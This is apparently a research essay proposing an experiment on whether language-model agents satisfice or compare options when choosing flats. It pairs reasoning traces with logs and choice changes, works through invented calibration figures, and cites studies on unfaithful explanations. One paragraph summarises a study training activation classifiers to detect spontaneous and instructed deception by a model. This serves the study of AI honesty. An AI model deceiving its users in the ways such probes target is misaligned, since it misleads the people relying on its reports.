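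More choice also led to worse outcomes. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers sometimes arrived first. A satisficer that insisted on all the customer's requirements would refuse such offers, so if this explanation is right, the agents either had a low threshold or favoured early offers regardless of quality.

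These results come from 2025 models, but the same market could test newer ones. If the customer wants outdoor seating and the first offer comes from a restaurant without it, a satisficer whose standard includes outdoor seating should refuse and take the next suitable offer. An agent with a strong bias towards early offers would often accept the first. The experimenter could then make all three offers suitable, deliver them before the agent can pay, and make the third much cheaper. An agent that compares offers should take the third, while a satisficer should still take the first if its price is acceptable.

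## A worked test that combines the trace with the choices

*A new task format for investigating information search and organization* explains that psychologists usually identify a person's decision strategy either from their choices or from the information they look up. The experiment proposed here applies both methods to a language model and also codes its reasoning trace. It has not been run, but published work supports several of its steps.

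### The task

An agent has to choose one of six flats for a client. The page lists only the six addresses, in random order. Opening a flat reveals its rent, its size and the walk to the station, and the prompt includes the client's method for turning these into a score out of 10. The agent can open flats in any order, go back to them, and choose at any time. A log records every opening.

The prompt contains the scoring formula, so the experimenter knows each flat's score. Asking the model which attributes matter most to its choices would be less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named as decisive matched the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time. Calculating a score also takes some writing, so the trace is more likely to record the search.

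The software assigns values to flats in the order the agent opens them. If the sequence is 5, 7, 9, 6, 8, 4, the first flat opened is worth 5 and the second is worth 7, whichever addresses the agent picks. This lets the experimenter decide what the agent finds at each step. It is equivalent to a random order because the agent can't tell a flat's quality from its address.

Each sequence also has a changed version in which the sixth flat is worth 10. This late improvement should change a comparing agent's choice but not a satisficer's. An agent that stops at the second flat sees the same information in both versions, so its choice can differ only by chance. Repeating the original version shows how often that happens.

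Other menus use the same six values in different orders, but the best flat must not come first or last. If it came first, a trace that covered only that flat would fit either rule. If it came last, a comparing agent would choose the sixth flat in both versions. Of the 720 possible orders, 480 avoid both problems.

In half the runs, the experimenter tells the model that the client would be satisfied with 7 points but would prefer more. In the other half, the experimenter tells it only that the client prefers more points. With a stated standard, the experimenter knows which threshold to look for, but stating it may also encourage the model to satisfice. Without one, the experimenter has to estimate the threshold from the values at which the model stops, as Caplin, Dean and Martin did with their students.

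### Predictions and simulated choosers

Before running any model, the experimenter should write down each rule's predictions and test the analysis on simulated choosers whose rules are known. Here is what five of them would do with the sequence 5, 7, 9, 6, 8, 4:

| Simulated chooser | Flats opened | Choice | Choice if the sixth flat is worth 10 | Same-step difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfices with a threshold of 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
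| Compares all six | 6 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Opens three and takes the best | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Opens two and takes the second | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Opens all six and takes the first worth 7 or more | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The last column covers all the sequences. For runs in which the agent opens a second flat, the column shows the probability that the agent stops there if that flat is worth 7 or more, minus the probability that it stops there if the flat is worth less.

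Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show why the comparison has to be made at the same step. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested whether useless results made question-answering agents stop searching, using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The original measure compared stopping after four or five failures with stopping after one or two. A simulated agent that always stopped at its sixth action, whatever it had found, scored +0.50, because long runs of failures also come later in a search. On a measure that compared different histories at the same step, this agent scored zero, while an agent that stopped after five useless results scored +0.38.

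Zhang and colleagues defined this second measure after seeing some of their results, so they fixed their predictions in advance and tested it again on 300 new questions. All 19 tests passed. An experimenter studying flats could likewise develop the coding rules on a pilot set and keep other sequences for the real test. Hou and Tang kept their predictions and analysis plan in a version-control system, which recorded when they fixed them.

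### Calibration with instructed rules

The next step is to find out how often the trace signatures are wrong, because plausible measures can fail badly on cases where the answer is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models so that they gave the same answer for different reasons. One version believed that Rihanna was a researcher and another that she was a lawyer, so both denied that she was a singer, and each version's explanation was wrong for the other. The seven faithfulness measures they tested often did no better than chance at telling the right explanation from the wrong one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that known cases of this kind are tied to particular tasks, which is a reason to calibrate the signatures on the flats themselves.

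In the calibration runs, the prompt instructs the model either to satisfice, by opening flats one at a time and taking the first worth at least 7 points, or to compare fully, by opening all six and taking the one with the most points. A coder who doesn't know which instruction the model received then decides whether each trace shows an early stop. We then calculate the share of satisficing runs coded as stopping early and the share of full-comparison runs mistakenly coded that way.

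A model may not follow the instruction, though. When Zhang and colleagues told agents to answer after five useless results in a row, the same-step measure was 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 for Qwen3-32B. It was 0.37 and 0.33 when the software enforced the rule by blocking every action except answering. Two other models answered early regardless of what they had found.

The experimenter can check the log to see whether the model complied. A satisficing run should stop at the first flat worth 7 or more, and a comparing run should open all six. The experimenter shouldn't also require the comparing model to choose the best flat, because that would exclude the mistakes the calibration is meant to count.

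Software could enforce the rules here too, by locking the remaining flats once the agent has opened an acceptable one or by refusing a choice until it has opened all six. But the agent could open all six without comparing them, and if the software ends the search, the agent makes no decision to stop that its trace could record.

Recording the model's verdict separately from its action is also worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful, and then discarded the copy. The agents correctly called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. In the test with flats, the model would be asked whether the latest flat is good enough. If it says yes and keeps opening flats, that verdict is not what ends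 its search.

### Why an instructed rule may read differently

The calibration runs may make the signatures look more reliable than they are, because the instructions can affect what the model writes in its trace. A model told to take the first flat worth 7 points may write that B has 7 points and meets the requirement, so the search is over. A model that satisfices spontaneously might write only that B looks ideal. A model told to compare everything has a reason to list all six flats, whereas one that compares them all unprompted may write up only the best two.

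Research on deception provides a rough parallel. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, but accuracy was only 89% in the reverse direction. When classifiers trained on instructed examples had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, they recognized just 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The study covers one model, and its classifiers used activations rather than text, but it suggests that an instructed behaviour can be easier to detect than the same behaviour when it arises spontaneously.

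Researchers can also train a model to follow a rule instead of instructing it to. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent weighed five attributes using random weights that never appeared in the training data. The models' new choices followed these weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. But when the models were asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, their answers correlated only about 0.5 with the weights they were actually using.

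An experimenter could train one copy of a model on the actions of a satisficer and another on those of a full comparer, check from the log that each had learned its rule, and then read the reasoning they write. The training data should leave out reasoning, or the models would learn to describe the rule as well as follow it.

Training also has side effects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as rules for deciding whether to buy a car. These models' reasoning on mathematics problems was easy to distinguish from the original model's, and its score on a measure of naturalness was 47% of the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse responses raised that score significantly. If instructed and trained models have similar error rates, the experimenter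 can be more confident in both. If the rates differ, it is safer to use the less favourable ones.

### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. It shows how much one could learn from the trace and the choices alone, when the prompt contains the whole menu and there is no log.

Suppose the calibration finds an early-stop trace in 80% of satisficing runs and 40% of comparing runs. Such a trace is then twice as likely under satisficing. Suppose also that when the last flat becomes the best, the choice stays the same in 95% of satisficing runs and 10% of comparing runs. An unchanged choice is then 9.5 times as likely under satisficing.

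Now an uninstructed model leaves an early-stop trace and sticks with its choice. If satisficing and full comparison were equally likely beforehand, and the errors in the two measures are independent, the odds are

2 × 9.5 = 19 to 1,

which is a probability of 95%. The choice alone would give 90%, and the trace alone 67%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the model skims the later flats in some comparing runs, it may both write a short trace and overlook the improved flat, so the two errors would occur together. Suppose that 90% of the comparing runs in which the choice stays put also have an early-stop trace, instead of the 40% that independence implies. The overall error rates don't change. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 runs under each rule, keeping the errors independent in the satisficing runs.

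| Trace and choice | Satisficing runs | Comparing runs, independent errors | Comparing runs, shared errors | Probability of satisficing, independent errors | Probability of satisficing, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop, choice stays | 760 | 40 | 90 | 95% | 89% |
| Full coverage, choice stays | 190 | 60 | 10 | 76% | 95% |
| Early stop, choice moves | 40 | 360 | 310 | 10% | 11% |
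| Full coverage, choice moves | 10 | 540 | 590 | 2% | 2% |

With shared errors, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1. This is slightly lower than the odds from the choice alone, so the early-stop trace adds no support for satisficing. If the choice stays the same, a trace with full coverage would now be better evidence for satisficing than an early-stop trace, because when a comparing model overlooks the last flat, it nearly always writes a short trace.

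The calibration should therefore count all four combinations, not just the error rate of each measure. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did something similar when they applied two tests of faithfulness to the same written steps. In their results, 111 steps passed only the text-editing test and 14 passed only the activation test, which the two overall pass rates could not have shown.

The trace's likelihood ratio may also differ between instructed and spontaneous writing. If spontaneous satisficers leave early-stop traces 60% of the time and spontaneous comparers 50%, the ratio drops from 2 to 1.2. Even with independent errors, the combined odds of satisficing would then be 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92%.

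These probabilities also assume that the model uses one of the two rules. A model that opens three flats and takes the best would keep its choice too and produce a short trace. Ruling out this third rule requires either the same-step measure or a calibration run for that rule.

### When the evidence conflicts

With the log restored, there are three records to compare. The log is the best evidence of what the agent saw, and the change in its choice is the best evidence of what influenced its decision. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the deciding factors in their shopping agents' written reasoning, but they too considered the causal evidence from the trials more reliable.

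In the table, "stays" means that the agent makes the same choice when the sixth flat is worth 10.

| Trace | Log | Choice | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | Stopped early | Stays | Satisficing, or a fixed number of openings | Lower the accepted flat to 6 and see whether the agent opens another |
| Full coverage | Opened all six | Moves | Full comparison | Change a written score and let the model continue |
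| Early stop | Opened all six | Moves | Full comparison with a short write-up | Check whether the visible trace is a summary |
| Early stop | Opened all six | Stays | The agent takes the first acceptable flat, or favours a position | Lower the chosen flat to 6 and see which one replaces it |
| Full coverage | Opened all six | Stays | The written comparison did not decide the choice | Use forced answer completion after each flat |
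| Full coverage | Stopped early | Stays | The trace covers flats the agent never opened | Look for invented details and grouped dismissals |
| Either | Stopped early | Moves | Chance, or the page gives away a flat's value | Repeat the original version and inspect the page |

One pair of runs is not enough for any of these readings.

### How many runs

Suppose the experimenter runs 200 pairs under each instructed rule and gets the invented error rates above. The 95% interval for the trace's ratio of 2 would be about 1.7 to 2.4. The interval for the choice's ratio of 9.5 would be wider, at 6.3 to 14.4, because that ratio depends on the 20 pairs under the comparing rule in which the choice did not change. The combined ratio of 19 would depend on eight pairs, with an interval of about 10 to 38. With 1,000 pairs under each rule, that interval would narrow to about 14 to 26.

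These intervals assume that every pair uses a different sequence. Ten pairs on each of 20 sequences would be worth less than 200 pairs on 200 sequences, because a model tends to behave similarly each time it sees the same values. If results on the same sequence have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 pairs carry about as much information as

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71

independent ones. Hou and Tang made 32 requests for each puzzle, but calculated their intervals by resampling groups of related puzzles instead of single answers. An experimenter with a fixed budget should add sequences before adding repeats.

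### Mixed rules and shifting thresholds

A model may satisfice on some runs and compare all the options on others. In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* (2026), people opened up to ten boxes and decided when to accept a value. About 41% stopped within the first three boxes and 50% at the sixth, ninth or tenth. An average stopping position would have hidden this split, so the experimenter should report the whole distribution.

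The calibration can also estimate the mixture. If a share m of runs are satisficing and the rest are comparing, the choice should stay put in

0.95m + 0.10(1 − m)

of them. If it stays put in 61% of runs, m is 60%. The traces provide a separate estimate, since early stops should appear in 0.80m + 0.40(1 − m) of runs, which is 64% when m is 60%. If early stops appeared in 78% of runs instead, the traces would imply that 95% of runs were satisficing. So large a disagreement would suggest that the calibration does not fit spontaneous writing, or that the model is using a third rule. Neither estimate requires the two kinds of error to be independent.

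Some runs may not match any rule on the list. Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of eight search procedures plus random choice among the valid solutions, and the procedures accounted for only about half to three-quarters of the probability of the models' answers. A mixture for the flats should include a similar category for choices that the rules don't explain.

The threshold may also depend on the size of the menu, as it did for the students in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment. Because the software assigns values by order of opening, the experimenter can list six addresses in one run and 24 in another while keeping the first six flats the agent opens the same in both. If the agent accepts the 7 on the short menu but passes it over and takes the 9 on the long one, its threshold has risen from at most 7 to above 7. The experimenter should therefore estimate the threshold separately for each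 menu size.

The trace's error rates also need to be measured again at each menu size. A model that has compared 24 flats is less likely to write about all of them than one that has compared six, so early-stop traces may become more common among comparing runs as the menu grows.
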